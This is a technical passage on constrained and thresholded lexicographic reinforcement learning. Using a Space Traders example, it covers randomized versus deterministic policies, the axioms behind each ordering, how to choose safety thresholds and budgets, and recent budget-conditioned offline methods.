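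The method may also relax limits that are feasible. *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023), which introduced this approach for supervised learning, reports that the algorithm hardly changes a requirement that is easy to meet, substantially relaxes one that is feasible but close to infeasible, and replaces an infeasible one with a version that can be met. The paper also shows that penalizing relaxation in proportion to its size is equivalent to a fixed penalty, provided the requirement is not exceeded. Relaxation therefore suits limits that are really preferences, such as a target for energy use. A designer with a legal limit should allow relaxation only after the feasibility test has failed, and only if someone has the authority to approve it.

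### Handing over control

A human or a backup controller may be able to meet a threshold that the agent can't, so the designer can add "hand over" to the agent's actions. If a human pilot completes 97% of missions on the closed-route map, τ = 0.95 becomes feasible, and the optimal deterministic policy under both formulations is to hand over. If the backup is no safer than the agent, handing over doesn't help meet the threshold, although it may settle who is responsible.

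Kolobov and colleagues model a similar situation by letting the agent give up. Wherever the expected cost of reaching the goal is D or more, the agent takes a penalty of D and stops. For a traveler who might miss a concert, D could be the price of the ticket. For people climbing Mount Everest, Kolobov and colleagues treat the penalty for death as infinite and instead rank policies lexicographically, first by the chance of reaching the summit and then by the expected cost of successful climbs.

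A backup can also replace individual decisions. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) notes that the replacement can guarantee safety but may not be best for the task. It lists these replacements as one source of imperfect policy updates and proves that training still reaches a near-optimal solution if the imperfection is bounded.

The handover has to come early enough to work. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with emergency braking. A car that checks only whether its next position is outside a forbidden area will pass the check at every step until it is too close to stop. By then no policy can keep it out, so handing over to a human driver or backup controller would not help. The check that triggers a handover should therefore test whether the backup could still stop safely from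 the next state.

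## Whether the policy may choose actions at random

Even when a threshold is feasible, the best policy that meets it may choose some actions at random. In Space Traders with τ = 0.88, the mixture of Teleport and Indirect described earlier is 3.3 time units faster than DI, the best deterministic policy. The standard linear program for CMDPs finds this mixture.

### The linear program

The program's variables are expected numbers of visits, called occupancy measures. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t. The program is to

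maximize Σ x(s, a) r_R(s, a)

subject to

Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

Σ x(s, a) r_S(s, a) ≥ τ,

x(s, a) ≥ 0.

P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. The first constraint ensures that the agent is in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The second is the safety threshold. The policy takes action a in s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total visits to s.

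In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári proves that under a limit on the average, an agent that may randomize gains nothing from memory. For any policy, even one whose actions depend on the whole history of the episode, dividing the occupancy measure of each state-action pair by the total for its state gives a policy that depends only on the current state. This policy has the same expected visits, and therefore the same J_S and J_R.

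In Space Traders, a ship visits each state at most once and there is no discounting, so the expected visits are probabilities. Write A_I for the probability that a ship takes Indirect from A, B_T for the probability that it reaches B and takes Teleport, and so on. With the mean rewards from the table of actions, the program is to

maximize −12 A_I − 5.5 A_D − 10 B_I − 7.9 B_D

subject to

A_I + A_D + A_T = 1,

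B_I + B_D + B_T = A_I + 0.9 A_D + 0.85 A_T,

B_I + 0.9 B_D + 0.85 B_T ≥ 0.88,

with no variable negative. The solution is A_I = 0.2, A_T = 0.8 and B_I = 0.88, with the other variables at zero. This is the earlier mixture, with 80% Teleport and 20% Indirect on the way out and always Indirect home. Its task return is −12 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.88 = −11.2.

This policy randomizes in only one state, and randomizing in one state is always enough when there is one limit. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of nonzero variables is at most the number of constraints (not counting x ≥ 0). Space Traders has one balance constraint for each of its two states and one safety constraint, so a corner has at most three nonzero variables. Each state that the ship visits needs at least one, so at most one state can have a second action. If the policy is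 safer than the threshold requires, the surplus counts as one of the three nonzero variables, and the policy is deterministic. Szepesvári cites Altman's book for the general result that a CMDP with n limits has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most n states.

### The lexicographic order gives the same answer

If the thresholded lexicographic order covers randomized policies, this mixture also ranks first there, as it must under the equivalence proved earlier.

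The difference between CMDPs, which may need randomized policies, and lexicographic methods, which return deterministic ones, comes from the algorithms. Lexicographic Q-learning selects one action in each state. Suppose the ship will take Indirect home. From A, the probabilities of success are then 1.00 for Indirect, 0.90 for Direct and 0.85 for Teleport. The algorithm discards Teleport because it misses the threshold on its own, and never randomizes between it and a safer action. If a comparison with a CMDP solver shows a gap of 3.3 time units, that gap comes from the policies each method allows, since the two objectives agree.

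Part of that gap arises because mixing uses up the 0.02 by which DI exceeds the threshold. But mixing also saves time at DI's own success probability. Taking Teleport out two-thirds of the time and Indirect the rest, and always returning by Indirect, succeeds with probability 0.90 and takes 13 time units, 1.5 fewer than DI. Vamplew and colleagues give a mixture that beats DI on both returns. It follows TI with probability 0.65 and II with probability 0.35, for a success probability of 0.9025 and a travel time of 13.225.

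### Why a fixed weight cannot find the mixture

A designer might hope to replace the constraint with the right weight on success and then solve an ordinary MDP. For a weight λ, the score of a policy is J_R + λ J_S:

| λ | Score of TI | Score of DI | Score of II | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 58 | TI |
| 90 | 68 | 66.5 | 68 | TI and II tie |
| 100 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 78 | II |

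The optimal Lagrange multiplier is 90. At this weight, no deterministic policy scores above 68, and a randomized policy's score is an average of deterministic scores, so it can't exceed 68 either. Any policy that meets the threshold therefore has

J_R ≤ 68 − 90 × 0.88 = −11.2,

which proves that the 80/20 mixture is optimal.

The weight gives the right task return, but it doesn't identify the policy. TI, II and every mixture of them tie at 68. A solver could return TI, which misses the threshold, or II, which takes 10.8 time units longer than necessary. Changing the weight slightly makes either TI or II the unique best policy, so it still doesn't produce the mixture.

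Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that finding the optimal weights is enough to solve a CMDP. Fixing the weights turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. That policy can't solve a CMDP in which every deterministic policy is suboptimal. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, but only the even mix leaves the opponent no way to profit by changing. In Space Traders, the multiplier would stay constant only at the 80/20 mixture of TI and II. With more TI, the policy would miss the threshold and the multiplier would rise. With more II, the multiplier would fall.

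Getting even the task return right depends on knowing the transition probabilities. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) considers agents that must meet the threshold under the worst transition probabilities in a given set, perhaps because the simulator differs from the real environment. There, the bound from the best multiplier may no longer equal the best attainable return. The paper also shows that the best policy may have to depend on how much safety return has already been collected, because this amount can change which final action is best.

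### The axioms behind the difference

Decision theory explains why the strict lexicographic order never needs a random choice and the thresholded order sometimes does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that a ranking of uncertain prospects amounts to maximizing the expected value of a single number exactly when it satisfies four axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, require a consistent ranking of all prospects. The other two concern mixtures:

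- **Independence.** If X ranks above Y, then a mixture of X and Z ranks above a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions, whatever Z is.
- **Continuity.** If X ranks above Y and Y ranks above Z, then some mixture of X and Z ranks equal to Y.

The strict order violates continuity. Suppose a new route always succeeds and takes no time. It ranks above II, which ranks above TI. Any mixture of the new route and TI has some chance of failure, so it ranks below II, however small the share of TI. The new route alone ranks above II, so no mixture ranks equal to II.

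But the strict order satisfies independence. Mixing X and Y each with the same Z, with weight p on X and on Y, multiplies both the difference in their safety returns and the difference in their task returns by p. The differences keep their signs, so the ranking stays the same. Hausner proved in 1954 that a ranking satisfying all the axioms except continuity is a lexicographic comparison of expected values.

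Adding a threshold breaks independence. With τ = 0.88, DI ranks above TI because TI misses the threshold. Now mix each of them half and half with II:

| Policy | J_S | J_R | Clipped J_S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI | 0.90 | −14.5 | 0.88 |
| TI | 0.85 | −8.5 | 0.85 |
| Half DI, half II | 0.95 | −18.25 | 0.88 |
| Half TI, half II | 0.925 | −15.25 | 0.88 |

Both mixtures meet the threshold, so task return determines their order and the mixture with TI ranks higher, which reverses the earlier order. The order also reverses in the CMDP if we rank feasible policies above infeasible ones and rank the feasible ones by task return.

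Continuity also fails under both. The 80/20 mixture of TI and II ranks above DI, which ranks above TI. Adding any more TI to that mixture takes it below 0.88 and so below DI.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example for CMDPs, and its violation of independence carries over unchanged to the thresholded order. Its continuity example, which uses two-step histories of left (L) and right (R) moves, wrongly treats RR as infeasible, although RR meets the limit in the paper's table. Replacing RR with LR gives the intended violation.

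Under independence, randomizing can't help. If X ranks at least as high as Y, replacing some of X with Y can't improve it, so no mixture ranks above its best component. The thresholded order violates independence because it ranks the 80/20 mixture above both TI and II.

This fits an earlier result by Shakerinava and colleagues that, under a strict order, some deterministic policy is optimal from every state. They derive it from a theorem that, in finite problems, a policy is optimal from every state exactly when it always takes actions with the lexicographically highest value. Choosing one such action in each state therefore gives an optimal deterministic policy. They attribute the contrast with CMDPs to independence, citing Bowling and colleagues.

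The theorem assumes that every objective has a discount factor below 1 after every event. Without discounting, an agent may lose nothing by waiting one more step, so a policy whose every action looks optimal might wait forever. This assumption excludes the paper's model of a single catastrophic outcome, in which the safety component has a discount factor of exactly 1 until the episode ends. It also excludes Space Traders, but an episode there has only two steps, so working backward from the last step finds the best policy. Indirect is best at B, and given that choice, Indirect is also best at A.

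Violating independence does not necessarily make the thresholded order irrational. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axiom's appeal with someone who prefers an apple to a banana, and who should still prefer the apple when a coin flip might give them chocolate instead. In Space Traders, though, a limit on the average makes the other outcome of the flip matter, because the safety of II makes up for the risk in TI. A designer who wants such a limit has already accepted this. One who finds independence compelling can use a weighted sum or a strict order.

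### The case for and against randomizing

Szepesvári expects people to be reluctant to accept randomization in many applications. If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable for the result and how anyone could explain or reproduce it. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Deterministic policies are also easier to implement and help several agents coordinate. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik, 2022) points out that doctors usually may not pick treatments at random for identical patients. Clinical trials are an exception, but they normally need the patients' consent.

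Another objection is that a single draw can turn out badly. The 80/20 mixture's 88% chance of success is an average over two routes. Four ships in five take a route with an 85% chance of success, and the fifth takes one that is certain to succeed but lasts 22 time units. Vamplew and colleagues accept that for many problems the more consistent results of a deterministic policy may be preferable.

Some of these objections have practical answers. Controlled pseudorandom numbers make the choices reproducible, although Szepesvári thinks accountability and explanation remain problems. Instead of choosing at random, a shipping company could send every fifth ship by Indirect. The averages would be the same, and anyone could check the rule. But the rule wouldn't help the crew of a ship assigned to Teleport, because Teleport would still have a 15% chance of failure.

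When an agent makes many choices in an episode, it can randomize at each step instead of once at the start. Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent takes a risky action, with a cost of 1, on an average of 20% of them. If it draws once at the start to decide whether to take the risky action throughout, a fifth of episodes cost 100 and the others cost nothing. If it draws at every step, the average cost is still 20, but the standard deviation is only 4, so nearly all episodes cost between 10 and 30. Both policies have the same expected visits, so they are the same solution to a linear program, and the designer has to choose between them separately.

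Even under a deterministic policy, the outcome of an individual episode depends on chance, since pirates stop one DI ship in ten. Unlike the risk from pirates, a policy's randomness is the designer's choice. The objection that some episodes get bad draws is strongest when different people bear the results of different episodes, but then it is largely an objection to limiting the average. A designer who rejects randomization for this reason should reconsider whether a limit on the expected value is right.

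### Finding the best deterministic policy

Ruling out randomization makes the problem harder to solve. When the limits apply to expected values, linear programming finds the best randomized policy in polynomial time, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a single limit. McMahan traces the hardness result to Feinberg's 2000 work.

A small knapsack problem shows the source of the difficulty. An agent reaches three items in turn and takes or leaves each one, and the expected total weight must be at most 5.

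| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 3 |

The best randomized policy takes items in order of value per unit of weight until it reaches the weight limit. It always takes items 1 and 2 and takes item 3 with probability 2/3, for an expected value of 24. Dropping item 3 makes the policy deterministic but lowers its value to 16. The best deterministic policy takes items 2 and 3, for a value of 22, and leaves out item 1, which has the most value per unit of weight. Rounding the randomized solution doesn't find this policy, so an algorithm may have to search over combinations of items, whose number doubles with each item added.

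McMahan's 2024 algorithm finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy in polynomial time when there is one limit, either on the expected cost or on the cost of every episode. It reverses the problem by fixing a task return and looking for the safest policy that achieves it. Each state carries a demand, which is the task return the agent must still earn from there. When the agent takes an action, it also sets the demands for the possible next states. For a ship at A with a demand of −14.5, the options are:

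| Action at A | Demand at B | Safest action at B that meets it | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | −2.5 | Teleport | 0.85 |
| Direct | −10 | Indirect | 0.90 |
| Teleport | −17.06 | Indirect | 0.85 |

For Direct, the task return is −5.5 + 0.9 × (−10) = −14.5. The safest option succeeds with probability 0.90, which meets the threshold. For any higher demand, the best probability is 0.85 or less, so −14.5 is the best attainable task return and the policy is DI. Lexicographic Q-learning produced ID because it fixed the action at B before accounting for how the ship got there. Here the action at B depends on the demand, which reflects how the ship got there.

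The number of possible demands can grow exponentially, so the algorithm rounds them. It rounds only task returns, not costs, so the policy still meets its budget exactly and loses at most a chosen amount ε of task return. The time bound is proportional to H⁷S⁵A(r_max/ε)³ for H steps, S states, A actions and a largest reward of r_max. This is polynomial as long as rewards aren't extremely large, but doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 128. A second version guarantees a percentage of the best return, but only if rewards are never negative, so it wouldn't apply to travel times written as negative rewards.

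With two or more limits, even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm has to allow some violation. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) tracks a budget in the state instead of a demand and rounds the budgets. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best feasible one but may exceed each limit by ε. This version handles several expected limits, chance constraints and mixtures of different types. A designer who can't accept any violation could tighten every limit by ε first, but the result is then guaranteed only to earn at least as much as the best policy under the tighter limits, which may be much worse or may not exist.

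### How much return determinism costs

The loss from requiring a deterministic policy depends on the threshold. In Space Traders, it is zero at τ = 0.85 and τ = 1, where TI and II, respectively, are optimal even among randomized policies. When τ is just above 0.90, II is the only deterministic policy that meets the threshold, and it takes 22 time units, while a mixture takes only slightly more than 13.

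Helmeczi and colleagues measured the loss on six standard test problems in which the agent can't see the true state. In one, the agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it, and can listen only a limited amount before opening one. They approximated each problem with a grid of beliefs about the state and solved it as a linear program. To force a deterministic policy, they added a yes-or-no variable for each action at each grid point and allowed only one "yes" per point.

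When episodes had a fixed length of 5 or 20 steps, requiring a deterministic policy had little effect on expected reward in most of the problems but made the computation much slower. When episodes had no fixed end, deterministic policies tended to earn less reward, and the extra computing time was negligible.

The counting argument may explain the difference in reward. With one budget, the linear program's policy needs to randomize at only one combination of time and grid point. A 20-step problem with 200 grid points has thousands of combinations, so fixing the action at one of them usually changes little. A deterministic policy can also imitate a mixture by switching actions partway through a run. When the problem has no fixed end, the policy uses the same rule at every step, so one grid point can affect the entire run.

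These results are for approximate policies, some of which went over budget in simulation. In a maze problem with the smallest budget, the policy that was allowed to randomize exceeded its budget by 17%, so small differences in reward don't mean much.

### Limits on each episode

Randomizing can help under a chance constraint, as the 80/20 mixture does in Space Traders, where the threshold applies to the probability of success.

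Randomizing brings no gain under an almost-sure or anytime limit. For anytime limits, McMahan and Zhu prove that any randomized policy has a deterministic replacement that stays within the same budget and has at least as high a return. At each point, the replacement takes whichever of the randomized policy's possible actions leads to the highest return. This keeps it within the budget because the randomized policy never exceeds the budget, whichever actions it draws. The replacement may need to track the cost so far.

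Suppose a robot flips a coin to choose between a fast route and a slow one. If both routes keep it within its energy limit, it can take the fast one every time instead. But if the limit is on average energy use, the robot might be able to take the fast route only if it sometimes takes the slow one.

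## Choosing the threshold value

Vamplew and colleagues simply assume a threshold of 0.88 for Space Traders, but a designer has to get the number from somewhere. The problem is the same for a thresholded lexicographic objective and a CMDP, since the budget is the threshold with its sign reversed. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Decide how much harm is tolerable, in real units such as lost shipments per year.
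2. Convert that amount into the quantity the algorithm limits.
3. Find m, the best attainable safety return.
4. Find the best task return at thresholds around the proposed one.
5. Add a margin for estimation error, and keep the threshold some distance below m.

### Tolerable harm in real units

Suppose a shipping company flies 50 missions a year and can tolerate losing six shipments. It can then accept failure in 12% of missions, so τ = 0.88. Anyone at the company can check this reasoning and argue that six is the wrong number.

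A weight on safety is harder to check than a threshold. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers cannot translate a desired level of safety into the right weight before they run an algorithm. In Space Traders, even after a run, no one can infer the designer's intended threshold from the weight, because the optimal weight is 90 for every threshold between 0.85 and 1.

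The company also has to decide whether six lost shipments a year is an average or a maximum. If missions fail independently with probability 0.12, it loses more than six shipments in about 39% of years. To lose more than six in at most one year in twenty, it needs a success probability of about 0.933.

The cost function must also reflect how bad each event is. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. If each unsafe step costs 1, a robot that brushes against 25 obstacles for one step each has the same cost as a robot that stays in a dangerous area for 25 consecutive steps. They instead measure the expected length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which is 1 for the first robot and 25 for the second. A designer could limit that length or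 assign a higher cost to each further step of a run.

### Converting to the algorithm's units

Many algorithms limit a discounted total. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p at every step and each violation costs 1, its expected discounted cost is

p(1 + γ + γ² + …) = p / (1 − γ).

A violation rate of 1% per step with γ = 0.99 corresponds to a budget of 1.0. The highest possible discounted cost is 100, so a budget of 100 or more excludes no policies. For an episode of T steps with violation rate p per step, the budget is p(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ), which gives 0.63 for 100 steps at the same rate and γ.

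A budget of 1.0 doesn't bound the chance of a violation in an episode. With 1,000-step episodes and γ = 0.99, these three agents all have an expected discounted cost of 1.0:

| Behavior | Chance of at least one violation per episode |
|---|---|
| A 1% chance of a violation at each step, independently | over 99.99% |
| Violations at every step in 1% of episodes, none in the rest | 1% |
| One violation, at the first step of every episode | 100% |

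A designer who cares about the chance per episode needs a chance constraint or the much smaller budget that Markov's inequality gives.

In *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Giuseppi and Pietrabissa divide their limits by 1 − γ. They describe the original limits as applying to undiscounted cost, such as the probability that a balanced pole ever tilts too far. The division is correct for a rate per step, but not for an event that can happen only once in an episode. The discounted cost of such an event is never above 1, so with γ = 0.99, converting a 1% limit to 1.0 would allow the event in every episode. The correct budget is below 0.01, because an event at step t adds only γ^t to the discounted cost. If the event can happen as late as step 100, a budget of 0.01 × 0.99^100, or about 0.0037, guarantees a probability of at most 1%.

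Leaving the cost undiscounted avoids this conversion. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the task reward but not the cost. It also derives a limit for each action from the remaining budget and the number of steps left, since a policy can meet its budget on average and still take some unsafe actions.

### The benchmark limit of 25

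Papers often use a cost limit of 25, which comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues introduced. The robots move to goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, fragile vases and moving objects. By default, each unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows unsafe interactions in 2.5% of steps.

Ray and colleagues set the threshold at 25 for all three robots and both constrained difficulty levels, although the harder level has far more hazards. They give no safety reason for this value. It appears in a paragraph on hyperparameters, alongside network and batch sizes, and elsewhere they write that the choice of threshold is up to the system's designer. Their two Lagrangian methods earned 35% and 51% of an unconstrained agent's return on the easier level, and 13% and 15% on the harder one. Some of that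 loss may be due to the algorithms, but a limit based on tolerable harm would probably have differed between a robot that enters marked areas and one that hits moving objects.

A common limit is useful for comparing algorithms but is a poor default for a real system, especially if the units differ. Safety Gym's limit of 25 applies to the undiscounted total cost. In an algorithm that limits discounted cost with γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 would permit violations in 25% of steps. The equivalent discounted limit is 2.5.

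### The frontier and its slope

Space Traders has m = 1, because II always succeeds, so the proposed threshold of 0.88 is feasible. The designer still needs to know how much task return is lost by imposing it. The frontier gives the best attainable task return at each threshold, and a designer can trace it by solving the CMDP at several thresholds. Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, a method by Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, similarly breaks the search for the frontier into a sequence of single-objective constrained problems.

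| τ | Best deterministic policy | J_R, deterministic | J_R, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | TT | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | DT | −5.5 | −1.83 |
| 0.80 | TI | −8.5 | −5.17 |
| 0.85 | TI | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| 0.88 | DI | −14.5 | −11.2 |
| 0.90 | DI | −14.5 | −13.0 |
| 0.91 | II | −22 | −13.9 |
| 1.00 | II | −22 | −22 |

With randomized policies, the frontier consists of straight lines from TT to TI and from TI to II. Moving from TT to TI adds 12.75 percentage points of success and 8.5 time units, or 0.67 time units per point. Moving from TI to II adds 15 points and 13.5 time units, or 0.90 per point.

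The Lagrange multiplier λ is this slope. At τ = 0.88, λ is 90 time units per unit of success probability, or 0.90 per percentage point. For the company with 50 missions a year, raising τ from 0.88 to 0.90 saves an average of one shipment a year and adds 90 time units of travel. If the company values a shipment at less than 90 time units of travel, it has reason to reconsider the higher threshold. At the corners of the frontier, more than one value of λ is optimal. The range is 66.7 to 90 at τ = 0.85, and 90 or more at τ = 1.

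With deterministic policies, the frontier has steps, so λ is a poor guide to how much a small change in τ affects the return. Moving τ from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers the best return from −14.5 to −22, a loss of 7.5, because the next safer policy is II, which succeeds every time. The slope of 90 would predict a loss of 0.9.

Comparing the steps can also reveal an odd choice of threshold. By the earlier calculation, moving from TI to DI takes 120 extra time units for each failure avoided, but moving from DI to II takes only 75. A company willing to spend 120 time units to avoid a failure should therefore go all the way to II. Stopping at DI makes sense only if something changes at a particular failure rate, for example if an insurer cancels the company's policy when more than 12% of missions fail.

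Ray and colleagues prefer constraints because they think a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. They add that multi-objective methods have no standard equivalent, although the clipping that Gábor and colleagues introduced in 1998 does the same thing. But when they explain how to score training runs, they count all costs, including those below the limit, because they argue that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. If that is right, risk doesn't level off at the limit. Lost shipments, for example, have a saturation point only if something like an insurer's cutoff or a legal standard creates one, because the seventh lost shipment otherwise costs as much as the sixth.

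### Adding a margin

If the company needs a success probability of 0.88 and its simulator may overestimate that probability by up to 0.02, it can set τ = 0.90. With randomized policies, this margin adds 1.8 time units per mission.

With deterministic policies, DI remains the best policy when the margin raises τ to 0.90, but it then meets the threshold exactly. An algorithm that slightly underestimates DI's success will reject it and choose II. A threshold of 0.88 is more stable, since DI clears it by 0.02 and TI misses it by 0.03. The designer can keep τ at 0.88 and check separately that the chosen policy still meets the requirement after subtracting the possible error, as DI does. The size of that error depends partly on the number of test episodes.

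The threshold should also stay clear of m. Let F(τ) be the best task return at threshold τ when policies may randomize, and let π_m be a maximum-safety policy. At the optimal λ, no policy has a combined score J_R + λ(J_S − τ) above F(τ). Applying this to π_m gives

λ ≤ (F(τ) − J_R(π_m)) / (m − τ).

For τ = 0.88, the bound is (−11.2 + 22)/0.12 = 90, which is exactly the multiplier. As τ approaches m, the denominator shrinks to zero, and in many problems λ becomes very large and training slow or unstable. A threshold near m can also become infeasible if the environment changes. When pirates close the outward Indirect route, m drops to 0.90, so a threshold of 0.88 is still feasible but 0.91 is not.

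Sometimes the tolerable amount of harm is zero. If costs are never negative, no policy's cost can fall below that limit, so there is no room for a margin. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) designed the algorithm in *SB-TRPO* for this case. Each update need only achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available within the permitted step size, which leaves freedom to improve the task return. They show that in finite problems an idealized version reaches zero cost and the highest task return among zero-cost policies. A designer who needs a zero limit could consider a method like this before loosening the limit to make training easier.

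### Absolute thresholds and slack

The procedure so far produces an absolute threshold. A designer who sets slack instead, with τ = m − slack, never has an infeasible threshold, but the safety level then depends on the environment. On the original Space Traders map, a slack of 0.12 and a threshold of 0.88 are the same. They separate as the map becomes more dangerous (the table covers only deterministic policies):

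| Map | Absolute threshold of 0.88 | Slack of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | DI, succeeds 90% of the time | τ = 0.88; DI, 90% |
| Outward Indirect closed | DI, 90% | τ = 0.78; TI, 85% |
| Outward Indirect closed, and outward Direct succeeds only 80% of the time | no feasible policy | τ = 0.73; TD, 76.5% |

On the second map, DI is still available and succeeds 90% of the time, but the agent with slack abandons it because the best alternative has become worse. This is hard to defend if the threshold comes from a fixed amount of tolerable harm, but easier if the designer only wants to avoid giving up too much for small improvements.

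Wray and colleagues have this second aim. They also let the priorities and the slack depend on the situation. In their example, a car can drive itself on some roads. If the driver is tired, using those roads comes first, with no slack. If the driver is alert, travel time comes first, perhaps with some slack so that the car can drive itself for more of the route.

Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prefer slack for a different reason: a neural network's value estimates can be very inaccurate. Suppose two actions have true safety values of −0.05 and −0.08, but the network underestimates both by 0.1. A fixed threshold of −0.1 rejects both. A rule that accepts any action whose estimate is within 0.05 of the best one accepts both, because an error that affects all actions equally cancels out. But the rule would also accept both if the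 estimates were correct and the state were that dangerous, so it can't replace an absolute check.

Li and Czarnecki also calculate how little error the step-by-step clipping of Gábor and colleagues can tolerate. With a reward of −1 for a collision, a threshold of −0.1 and γ = 0.99, underestimating the next state's value by more than about 0.001 makes a safe action appear to miss the threshold.

When slack applies to each action, the designer has to multiply the acceptable total loss by 1 − γ to get the slack per action, as Wray and colleagues do. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.01 per action allows a total loss of 1, which is the full difference between never colliding and colliding immediately.

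The company could also combine an absolute threshold with slack by requiring a success probability that is at least 0.88 and no more than 0.05 below the best attainable probability, m. Then τ is the larger of 0.88 and m − 0.05. On the original map, τ is 0.95 and II is the best deterministic policy. On the map with the closed route, τ is 0.88 and DI is best. The threshold therefore rises in safer environments but never falls below 0.88.

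### A strict order when the attainable level is unknown

Sometimes the designer can't find m in advance, for example because a robot will work in unmapped buildings. An absolute threshold may then be infeasible in one building and needlessly low in another. The strict lexicographic order avoids both problems because it has no threshold, which is why Skalse and colleagues prefer it.

The learning algorithms still need a number. The Q-learning version by Skalse and colleagues treats actions as tied on safety if their estimated values differ by less than a tolerance. Their convergence theorem requires this tolerance to be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which they acknowledge designers generally can't know beforehand. (They presumably mean the smallest difference above zero, since the condition can't hold when two actions tie exactly, and the second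 objective matters only when they do.) With a larger tolerance, they prove only that the loss of safety is eventually at most the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. This is the same bound as for slack on each action, so a designer who picks a convenient tolerance has chosen a slack, perhaps without noticing.

The main objection to a strict order is that it gives up any amount of a lower-priority objective for a tiny gain in a higher-priority one. Wray and colleagues call it "too rigid" because it can't accept a minimal risk in return for a large cost reduction. In Space Traders the sacrifice is moderate, since choosing II over DI takes 75 more time units for each failure avoided. But in the earlier example with Cautious and Productive, the strict order gives up a task return of 100 for 0.001 of safety.

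A designer can first run a trial with the strict order to estimate m and the corresponding task return. If a small slack would raise the task return a lot, the designer can then judge whether the extra harm is acceptable. The strict order remains a good choice for harms that nobody would accept, whatever the gain, or when no one will be available to make that judgment.

### Setting the threshold after training

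Some methods let the designer change the threshold after the agent is trained. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa's method, which uses separate networks, allows this because it applies the thresholds only when the agent selects an action.

But each network estimates returns as if the agent will pursue only that network's objective from then on. In Space Traders with τ = 0.88, the safety network would estimate a success probability of 0.90 for Direct at A, because that estimate is based on the ship returning by Indirect. Direct therefore passes, and the task network rates it above Indirect. Direct also passes at B, with a success probability of 0.90, and takes less time than Indirect. The agent therefore follows DD, which succeeds only 81% of the time. Li and Czarnecki warn that in thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, the policies that pass this kind of test can be arbitrarily bad, even if some policy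 meets the threshold in every state.

Newer methods give the policy the budget as an input and train it on many budgets. Most of this work uses recorded data, so the agent never has to explore unsafely. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), or CAPS, addresses budgets that change after deployment and works as a wrapper around existing learning algorithms. An earlier method, the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), predicts each action from recent states and actions, a target for the remaining task return, and the remaining budget. After each step, it subtracts the reward from the return target and the cost from the budget.

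The user may ask for a return that the budget doesn't allow, and the model may then exceed the budget in trying to reach that return. In a comparison in *GAS* (2026), CDT exceeded tight limits and was overly cautious with looser ones. So its behavior depended on the budget, but not accurately enough for a designer to rely on the number.

Handling several budgets at once is harder still. *CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate predictor for each limit to estimate the return that is realistic under that limit. Another network weights these predictions and combines them into one target return, so the user doesn't have to supply it. On ten tasks with two or three limits each, CORMA's average cost was within every limit on all ten, while a version of CDT adapted to several limits achieved this on one. Ni and colleagues also tested combinations of budgets that were absent from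 training, but on only one task, which involved a drone with limits on collisions, high speed and low speed. Encouragingly, CORMA stayed within all three limits, while the other methods' violations grew as the budgets moved further from the training data.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, take an approach with a clearer guarantee, called BCRL. They first learn the lowest attainable expected cost from each state, V(s), and after each action, Q(s, a), ignoring the task. A starting budget is feasible if it is at least the average of V over starting states. During an episode with remaining budget δ, the agent may take only actions with Q(s, a) ≤ δ. When it reaches the next state s′, the budget becomes

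δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a)) / γ.

The agent thus gets the minimum budget it needs from s′, plus whatever the last action left unused.

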